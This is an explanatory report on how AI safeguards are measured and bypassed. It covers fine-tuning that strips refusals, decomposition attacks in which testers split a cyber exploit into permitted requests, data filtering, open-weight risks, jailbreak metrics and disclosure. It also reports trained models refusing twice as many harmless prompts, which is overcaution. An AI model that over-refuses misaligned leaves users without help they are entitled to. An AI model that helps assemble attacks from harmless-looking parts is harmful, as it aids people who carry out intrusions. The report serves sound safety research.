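Part of the gain came from the new format, since asking for an assessment and a decision without any training raised the average to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. General ability hardly changed, but both models refused at least twice as many harmless XSTest prompts as before, and more than half of those in XSB, another test of over-refusal. They seem to have become more likely to treat any prompt as an attack, as well as better at recognising real attacks. Llama improved much less against attacks written by people,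 which suggests that the automated training conversations left out some of the tactics people use.

### Harmful projects made of harmless parts

Like the fake grassroots campaign, a cyberattack can be harmful even though many of its parts look harmless. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs tried to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. In 10 sessions, they split the work into requests that were each defensive or educational and allowed by Anthropic's policy. Four sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. The other six produced none. The testers never showed Fable the overall aim in these sessions. When requests did state it, Fable's safeguards blocked them.

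This failure is modest, because the testers had to do a lot of manual work for each task and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar material. Refusal training can't easily correct it, since refusing any one of those requests would have been a mistake under the policy. In its tests of simulated influence campaigns, where users reveal their purpose gradually, Anthropic now grades partial help towards a harmful result as harmful. That can teach a model to connect the parts of one conversation. Account-level monitoring can connect separate conversations, but a provider can see only those that pass through its own systems.

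## How later fine-tuning and open weights weaken safeguards

Customers often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, so that it answers insurance questions better or writes in a company's house style. This changes the weights that produce the model's refusals, and can remove some of them. Unlike a jailbreak, which leaves the model unchanged, this loss affects everyone who uses the new version.

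### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model and, through OpenAI's paid service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a few harmful examples removed most of both models' refusals, even for kinds of request the examples didn't cover. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the refusals, but less. They warned that someone who fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students might wrongly assume that its original safety training still works.

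In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured accidental damage to safeguards in two models. They trained each model on everyday instructions with no harmful content, then counted how many harmful requests it answered. In some runs they adjusted all the weights, and in others they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

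| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

LoRA protected both models at first, but Llama lost much of that protection as the training data grew.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison, but Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. This drop suggests the training was fairly harsh. Earlier research they cite attributes much of the lost safety to aggressive training settings, so a careful customer might do less damage.

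Guo and colleagues tested whether a few unusual examples explain why fine-tuning on otherwise harmless data weakens safeguards, as some researchers had suspected. They trained Llama only on the 100 examples that conflicted least with its safety training, and it still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Choosing the data carefully can reduce the loss of safety but doesn't prevent it.

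### Why a short final stage is easy to undo

One explanation is that a model behaves somewhat elastically. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises this theory, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. Each dataset a model has learned from exerts a pull on it:

pull ∝ size of the dataset × change in the model's divergence from it

Models learn from far more pretraining text than safety data, so when new training changes a model, its behaviour tends to move back towards what it learned in pretraining. Instruction following also comes from a short final stage, but it probably survives better because ordinary fine-tuning data keep reinforcing it, while rarely including requests the model should refuse.

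Elasticity doesn't explain why training on a subject like mathematics would affect refusals. Safety seems to depend on relatively few of the billions of directions in which a model's weights can move. If an update pointed in a random direction, about d/n of its squared length would fall along d sensitive directions out of n. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million, which should be harmless.

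Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this calculation gives false reassurance, because training follows a path that can bend. The first updates may avoid the sensitive directions entirely. But if the new task's loss surface curves in the wrong way, later updates drift into them. Early in training, the distance moved along the sensitive directions then grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. The damage to safety grows with the square of that distance:

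loss of safety ≥ c · λ γ² t⁴

Here c is a constant, λ measures how sharply safety falls as the weights move in the sensitive directions, and γ measures how strongly the new task bends the weights' path towards those directions. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16, so a defence that checks only whether the first updates avoid the sensitive directions could miss most of the damage.

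The theorem covers only the early part of training, and its simplest form assumes the model starts out perfectly trained for safety. The growth must also level off at some point. In the table's runs where Guo and colleagues adjusted all the weights, harmful answers were no more common after 5,000 examples than after 100.

Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't seem to erase a model's ability to recognize harmful requests. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Those are too few examples to teach a model which requests are dangerous. Inside the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusing was still present, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Customers who test their fine-tuned models for this damage can therefore repair much of it with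 a small number of safety examples.

### RefusalGuard

It would be better to avoid the damage in the first place. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, propose a way to do this that leaves all of the model's original weights frozen. Small added modules learn the new task by editing the model's activations at selected layers. Before training starts, the method finds the few directions in those activations that are most closely tied to refusal, and it keeps them as a fixed reference. Training then minimises

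loss = L_task + λ · average ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

L_task is the usual penalty for doing the new task badly. The activations are h before an edit and h̃ after it, and P picks out the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The number λ, unrelated to the one in the previous formula, sets how strongly that part is penalized. If an edit moves the activations 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units along an unrelated one, the 3 units add a penalty of 9λ and the 4 units add none. The model can still learn in any direction, but the penalty discourages changes to its refusals.

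Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested RefusalGuard on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. In a stress test, they trained each model on a few harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA training, the models gave harmful answers to between 68% and 79% of the requests in three safety tests. With RefusalGuard, the range was 1% to 7%.

RefusalGuard was also compared with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 22–27% of requests with circuit breaking and to no more than 2% with RefusalGuard. The comparison somewhat favours RefusalGuard, because circuit breaking is designed to stop harmful answers in general rather than to protect refusals during later training.

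Most customers train on harmless data, so these results for Llama 3.1 8B are more relevant to them:

| Training data | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

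RefusalGuard reduced accuracy by about two points here, which many customers would accept. In the stress test, it reduced mathematics accuracy by around 9 or 10 points.

The method slows the loss of refusals but doesn't necessarily stop it. Over the longest training run, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 7% to 12%, compared with 41% without the penalty. A stronger penalty kept the rate at 7% but reduced task performance by about two more points.

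In the stress test, between 12% and 36% of the answers from models trained with RefusalGuard got the highest or nearly the highest harm rating, although the same models supposedly refused at least 93% of the requests. These figures are hard to reconcile, and Asif and Mohammadi Amiri don't explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, the very low attack success rates deserve some caution.

### When the developer runs the fine-tuning

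RefusalGuard works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can make that choice for its customers, because they upload examples and the developer trains and runs the model without handing over the weights.

The developer can also screen the uploaded examples, add safety examples, and test the new version before the customer gets it. Screening alone isn't enough, because Qi and colleagues found that examples with nothing explicitly harmful in them could still remove most of a model's refusals. Testing the finished model would probably catch that, but it might miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. The team expected backdoors to be a problem for safety audits.

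The filters around the model also remain in place after fine-tuning. An external classifier processes only text, so it works much as before even if the model refuses less often. A probe, which monitors the model's internal activations, may need retraining because fine-tuning can change them.

### When anyone can download the weights

The developer loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the model without filters or monitoring and fine-tune it on anything. People also share altered copies that no longer refuse, so a user doesn't need to know how to remove the refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

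*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing dangerous knowledge after training could work only where people use the model through an interface the developer monitors. For open-weight models, researchers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself or keep the model from acquiring it.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Tamper-resistant training tries to make such a change hard to reverse, for example by simulating attacks during training and teaching the model to withstand them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could consistently undo existing methods of both kinds within several hundred steps, and often sooner. One prominent tamper-resistance method was also expensive and made models write less fluently.

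Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this happens because fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more training can bring them back. This fits the quick recovery of refusals that Guo and colleagues saw, although here the ability that returns is the dangerous one.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Further training can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by filtering harmful biology documents out of a model's pretraining data. The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms, and about 92% contained too few to need further checking. A small classifier then screened the rest and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

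The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

The team measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version in which the model never saw the options together.

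On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, using about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't bring back the knowledge removed from the filtered models.

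A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking made this harder, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone, but no combination withstood every attack. If the information is easy to find, the model may provide little extra help.

Filtering pretraining data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other teams that removed toxic text from pretraining data found that their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or try to help with a crime without such facts.

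### How durable filtering is

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that learn from amino acid sequences rather than text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release them with open weights. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights.

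The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. This took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. In its summary of the study, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

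Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in the 2025 language model would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable training data. This sounds less encouraging than the results of O'Brien and colleagues, but the two are compatible, because withstanding ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement over a few hundred even though ten thousand steps are still cheap to run.

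Data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in dataset that, with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent would probably require rare expertise. But protein sequences are mostly in public databases. Filtering therefore probably protects more when it removes written expertise that is hard to collect than when it removes data that anyone can download.

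Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or to the sensitive data may also be necessary. One of their results suggests that narrow data controls could work. When they removed only some families of viruses from the data, the models mostly became worse at those families and did not compensate by learning from related ones.

The team trained each model only once and used a single design. In the largest model, most of the lost ability involved one family, the retroviruses, so the average is less informative about other viruses. The tests measured how well the models predicted proteins, not how much they would help someone cause harm.

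### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them lets outside researchers study a model closely and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. The research in this section depended on such access. Organisations can also run an open model on their own computers, which protects confidential data. It also gives defenders an alternative when a commercial model refuses to help, as Hugging Face found in July.

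Critics are mainly concerned that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open model has to judge the danger correctly before release and rely on safeguards that are easy to remove. Stephen Casper, who helped lead the 2025 filtering study, takes a middle position. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), he describes filtering as a way to balance safety and innovation in open-source AI.

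Bianco argues that restrictions on closed models burden defenders more than attackers, and this argument gets stronger as open models catch up. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

On these figures, safeguards on the strongest closed models delay attackers' access to a given cyber ability by roughly half a year. They may hinder less capable attackers more, since those attackers might lack the hardware or skill to run a large open model. A monitored service can also detect some of the people who try to misuse it.

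The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. In cybersecurity, they can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one. Half a year helps much less against a new pathogen, which nobody can patch like software. AISI's comparison covered only cyber tasks, so the gap in biology may be different. But if open models do catch up in biology, safeguards on closed models will protect people only as long as developers of open models can keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

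## How resistance to jailbreaks is measured, and current results

Testers have several ways to measure how hard a closed model's safeguards are to get around, from the share of requests the model handles safely to the hours an expert needs to break them. The same model can score nearly perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

### Three common measures

The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers without helping with the harm:

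harmless response rate = harmless answers ÷ harmful requests

Anthropic calculates the rate of harmless responses on requests that clearly break its policy, counting both refusals and safe completions as harmless. The rate therefore mainly shows how a model responds to people who ask openly, and gives little information about how it responds to people who disguise what they want.

The attack success rate covers those who try to get past the safeguards:

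attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Testers differ in what they count as one attempt, which can be a single message, a whole conversation, or a technique applied to a set of questions. If someone sends twenty messages in one conversation and only the last gets a harmful answer, the success rate is 5% counted by message and 100% counted by conversation.

The third measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, including time spent on failed attempts. It suits the most serious kinds of misuse because someone planning a large attack needs answers to many questions. But few people have the skill to do this, so each figure usually comes from a handful of testers, and a different team might have taken half as long or never succeeded.

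### How small rates add up

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 0.5%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the probability of at least one success passes 50% at the 139th attempt and reaches about 87% by the 400th. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its safeguards stop 99.5% of attacks even though an attacker who made 400 attempts would probably get through.

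Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that a tenth of all harmful requests get through 5% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 0.5%, but 400 attempts at one randomly chosen request succeed only about 10% of the time, because 90% of requests fail however often the attacker repeats them. When requests differ in how often they get through, the success rate over repeated attempts is always lower than the formula predicts.

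Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees which attempts fail can improve the next one, so p rises. If the provider closes the attacker's account after 20 attempts, the probability of success in the first example falls from 87% to just under 10%, unless the attacker has more accounts. A success rate for single attempts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts a real attacker would get.

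### What counts as a success

A model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer. Suppose one jailbreak stops 80% of refusals, but only 10% of the resulting answers are accurate and detailed enough to help anyone, so it works 8% of the time. Another stops only 20% of refusals, but 70% of its answers are useful, so it works 14% of the time. A grader that checks only for refusals would rate the first jailbreak four times as dangerous as the second.

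Anthropic's classifier tests avoid this error by counting a jailbreak as successful only if the harmful answer has at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. This standard is more meaningful but harder to apply, because the grader has to understand the subject.

Language models now do much of the grading, and the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas found that they agree far less on whether a response is harmful than on whether it is a refusal. A gap of a few points between two developers' models could therefore come from differences between their graders.

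Jailbreak resistance is easier to measure in cybersecurity than in biology, because a program can check whether a cyberattack worked. In one of Anthropic's tests, each task runs in an isolated environment and has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a directory of files. An automated test checks whether the attacker achieved the goal, and a separate grader looks for attackers that passed by cheating. Nobody can safely test whether instructions for a biological weapon work, so graders have to judge the text.

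### Fixed test sets and adaptive testers

A fixed test set uses the same prompts for every model. It is cheap to run, and the developer can repeat it after each change to see what improved. Its main weakness is that the prompts don't adapt to the model's responses. They also become less informative over time, because developers can train on published prompts or similar ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the results of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, uses private test items to keep them out of training data.

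Keeping a test secret doesn't stop it from becoming outdated, though. Llama 2 learned to refuse most of the prompts that had worked before, but Meta's testers kept finding new ones.

An adaptive tester, which can be a person or another model, changes its approach according to how the system responds. Anthropic's automated attacker is a language model without safety training that plays the part of a human red teamer. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust against this attacker as Fable 5.

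Before running that test, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven and upgraded the grader that detects cheating. It then tested Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 again, with eight runs for each. These four results can be compared with one another but not with the figures Anthropic published when it released the older models.

The result of an adaptive test also depends on how strong the attacker is. A weak attacker makes every system look robust, and if a developer improves its automated attacker each year, an unchanged model will appear to get worse.

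### Fable 5.1 on openly harmful requests

Anthropic's main test of single requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The company ran it on the model alone and again with the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai. It left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect the finished product. These are the harmless response rates:

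| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available there |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scores lowest of the five models, but on the chat site it is level with the best. A business that builds on the model without adding safety instructions gets roughly eleven times as many failures as the chat site. The model declined very few harmless requests in the matching test, so its high score on the chat site did not come from refusing everything sensitive.

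Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 5 by 1.67 percentage points. This gap is larger than the margins of error, so it is probably real. Most of it comes from questions about illegal drugs, which Anthropic grades strictly, and smaller parts come from questions about disordered eating and targeted violence. The gap does not mean that Fable 5.1 is worse in every area.

An average over 16 areas can also hide a serious weakness in one of them. If the areas were equally large and every failure on the chat site were in a single area, the failure rate in that area would be 7.5%, compared with the overall rate of 0.47%.

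Anthropic tests longer conversations separately. Its policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user, gradually steering the conversation towards something harmful. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own grading rules, so a higher score for child safety than for suicide and self-harm does not show that the model handles child safety better.

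The margins of error are much wider here. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 60% on suicide and self-harm and Mythos 5 scored 54%, each plus or minus 14 points, so they may not actually differ. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The chat site's system prompt helped close these gaps, particularly in biology, where the public version also has classifiers.

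Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.1's results may not hold for Fable 5.2, since Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 in some areas and worse in others.

### What outside testers achieved

Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards before its release. Anthropic reports their results as follows:

| Tester | Extent of the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
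| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, software flaws | 24 scenarios with a known flaw | Fable 5.1 found flaws, which the policy permits, but wrote no working exploit |
| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones |

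The number of times the testers succeeded depends on what counts as success. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted work on fixing a flaw and that the other ten involved only requests its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions still ended in a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. The count is 11 if it includes everything the testers reported, four if it includes attacks in which Fable 5.1 played some part, and zero if the model has to do the harmful work itself. Anthropic uses the last definition, which is reasonable for judging its filters, but the second may matter more to someone whose computer is hacked.

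The other results are imprecise because the samples are small. When an attacker fails on all 100 harmful questions, the true success rate on questions of that kind could be as high as about 3%. Two successes in 100 dual-use questions are consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%. Both ranges apply only to this automated attacker.

A search that finds no universal jailbreak is also only limited evidence that none exists. If a team like Trajectory Labs needed 40 hours on average to find one, and was equally likely to succeed in any given hour, it would still have about a 16% chance of finding nothing in 74 hours. If the average were ten hours, the chance would be less than 0.1%. The test therefore makes a universal jailbreak that is easy to find very unlikely, but one that would take a skilled team several weeks to find could well exist.

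Earlier experience supports this caution. Fable 5 was tested before its release, but outside researchers reported a bypass in the month it came out.

Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and says it has no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe class. The outside results fit that conclusion, but they provide little evidence about fraud, extremism or biology, where the model has different classifiers or none.

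### Expert time and the UK's findings

The UK's AISI has tested safeguards from several developers. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the expert effort required had risen about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

If the first jailbreak took ten minutes, a fortyfold increase would mean almost seven hours. Many people would spend ten minutes on a jailbreak out of curiosity or anger, but far fewer know enough to spend a working day on one productively. The extra hours also give a provider that monitors accounts much longer to notice them. A safeguard that experts can always defeat may therefore still stop most people who would misuse a model.

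The fortyfold increase comes from comparing only two models, so it cannot establish an industry-wide trend. A developer that invests little in safeguards may have seen no such increase. The finding is also a year old.

Expert time measures how much work it takes to discover a jailbreak, which only has to happen once. If the discoverer publishes the technique, the next attacker needs only minutes to use it. How long the technique stays useful then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes it, which discovery time doesn't measure.

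Hours of expert work are also becoming a less consistent measure, because automated tools now do part of the search. An expert supervising a program that makes thousands of attempts may record two hours for work that would previously have taken 50. A later model could then appear easier to break even though its safeguards are stronger. To compare results over several years, testers would need to report computing costs along with the hours.

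### Why developers' own figures rarely match

Many of the figures developers publish are percentages of requests refused, but developers test with different requests. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. Anthropic's higher figure of 99.53% for Fable 5.1 doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is less safe, because OpenAI's requests were jailbreak attempts about hacking and Anthropic's were open requests about 16 subjects.

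OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol in longer sequences of actions. The company says that, with this model, it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively. This makes sense as a safeguard, but it complicates measurement because a tester whose account has raised suspicion may face stronger protection than an attacker with a new one. A careful report should therefore include the account's status.

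Some developers' documents contain less information to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for its evaluation approach and safety policies.

Results may not be comparable even between two reports from the same company. Anthropic routinely updates its test prompts and warns that results for older models therefore differ from those in earlier system cards. The newer card allows a fair comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 because Anthropic ran both models on the same version of the test.

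### The same attacks on different models

Outside organisations can avoid many of these problems by running the same test on models from several developers. Gray Swan has tested 54 models with jailbreak attacks designed to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Some attacks use one message and others a longer conversation. The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each of three models released in November 2026. The last column uses the formula for repeated attempts to show how many attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of success, if all attempts were independent.

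| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance (chemical / biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 / 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 / 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 / 11 |

These rates are directly comparable because every model was tested on the same benchmark in the same month. Google's model was about four times as easy to break as GPT-6.2 Astra on chemistry and about twice as easy on biology. But if the last column were accurate, none of the three would be hard to break in absolute terms.

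One of Gray Swan's public contests suggests that the column overstates most attackers' chances of success. In the second half of November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, whose names Gray Swan withheld from them. They achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. If messages were independent, anyone who sent 100 at that rate would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model.

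Most participants never broke a model, while those who did succeeded 133 times each on average. Some of those who failed probably gave up after a few messages, but success still seems to depend heavily on skill. A developer relying only on the 2.8% average would overestimate the danger from casual users and underestimate it from experts.

Success rates also varied widely by model, from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These contest figures are not directly comparable to the benchmark rates in the table, because the contest counted user messages and its participants could adapt their attacks.

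### Measuring the cost in money

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses a measure that accounts for failed attempts. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four models under identical conditions in July. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

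Measuring resistance as a price makes it easy to relate to real attackers, since almost anyone planning a serious crime could find $300. For the two models that FAR.AI failed to break, the test gives only a lower limit on that price, because a better-funded attacker might have succeeded.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, in which the model refused only 59% of requests. The two tests probably covered different parts of the system, and the trained model can score poorly even if the full product is well protected. OpenAI gives the 59% figure in its discussion of the model's training. It also says that it had significantly strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, which an attacker using the public service has to get past as well. In addition, FAR.AI required the jailbreak to work reliably, while OpenAI's figure counts individual requests.

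### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis published the newest comparison of this kind, its Safety Index, on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public tests, including a version of OR-Bench, with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The launch version covers 56 models.

For each kind of harm, the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight because the harms are serious. Suppose, for example, that refusals count twice as much as answers in a weighted average. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would then score 90, a model with the two percentages reversed would score 85, and a model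 that refuses everything would score 67.

The index focuses on harms with no legitimate use, so it largely avoids the most difficult judgements. A high score does not show how a model would treat a security consultant whose request looks like a burglar's. The index also tests common techniques, so an expert could still jailbreak a high-scoring model within hours. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

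Artificial Analysis tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions. It sends requests to closed models through the developer's own service, where filters may catch what the model misses, and runs open-weight models on local computers without any safety classifiers. The aim is to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face. Many companies that offer open-weight models add filters, but an attacker can run the same models without them.

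Comparing a closed model with an open-weight one on this index means comparing a whole system with a bare model, so a gap between their scores does not show which developer did better safety training. Two open-weight models are easier to compare, because both rely on trained refusals alone. If a business runs an open-weight model behind its own filters, the score probably understates the model's resistance to jailbreaks. The score may overstate resistance to a determined attacker, because someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away.

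## What developers and governments do when a safeguard is bypassed

The damage a jailbreak does depends partly on how long it keeps working. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and that it suspected no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. Developers therefore have to plan how to fix jailbreaks as well as how to prevent them.

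### From a report to a repair

Suppose a researcher finds a technique that gets a model to answer questions about chemical weapons. The researcher reports it privately, because a public post would give the technique to anyone who wanted it. To judge how severe the problem is, the developer's staff try to reproduce the result, check whether the technique works on other questions, and ask subject experts whether the answers are accurate. A minor jailbreak can wait for the next round of training. For a serious one, they retrain the filter at once, and may widen the safety margin or withdraw the model until the new filter is ready. Before deploying the new filter, they test it on harmless requests to check that it doesn't block them. If the technique could endanger the public or work on other companies' models, they also tell the authorities and those companies.

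Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company prepared for jailbreaks related to weapons. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its filters, and paid more for techniques that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour if a skilled tester needed about 50 hours, the average in an earlier public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question in that challenge, only four got answers to all eight, each after at least 33 hours.

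A bounty for jailbreaks attracts reports only if the finder doesn't have a better offer. Anthropic hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials, and said it might raise its rewards if universal jailbreaks turned out to be worth more than it paid.

### How quickly a filter can learn

Anthropic tested rapid retraining on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, split in half by date. A language model wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and the company trained a classifier on them. The share of attacks in the later half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date imitates real use, where a filter trained on past attacks has to stop future ones. But all the prompts came from the same red teaming, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would.

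Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours, although putting it into production could take days. Retraining also increased false alarms, from 17.9% to 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought it could reverse much of this increase by adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data, but that would slow the repair.

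Partly because it could retrain so quickly, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The relationship is roughly

share of days exposed ≈ new jailbreaks per day × days each one keeps working

If one such jailbreak appeared every 30 days and each worked for three days, a jailbreak would be working 10% of the time, within Anthropic's forecast. If each worked for ten days, the share would be 33%. The forecast therefore depends on both finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

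Some weaknesses require a redesign rather than retraining. Anthropic allowed one to ten days for adjusting a classifier, but weeks to months for responding to attacks that reveal a flaw in the system's design. It later redesigned its system, replacing separate input and output classifiers with one that judges the whole exchange.

### Who can report a jailbreak

Many researchers who find a jailbreak have nobody suitable to report it to, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received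 only an automated reply.

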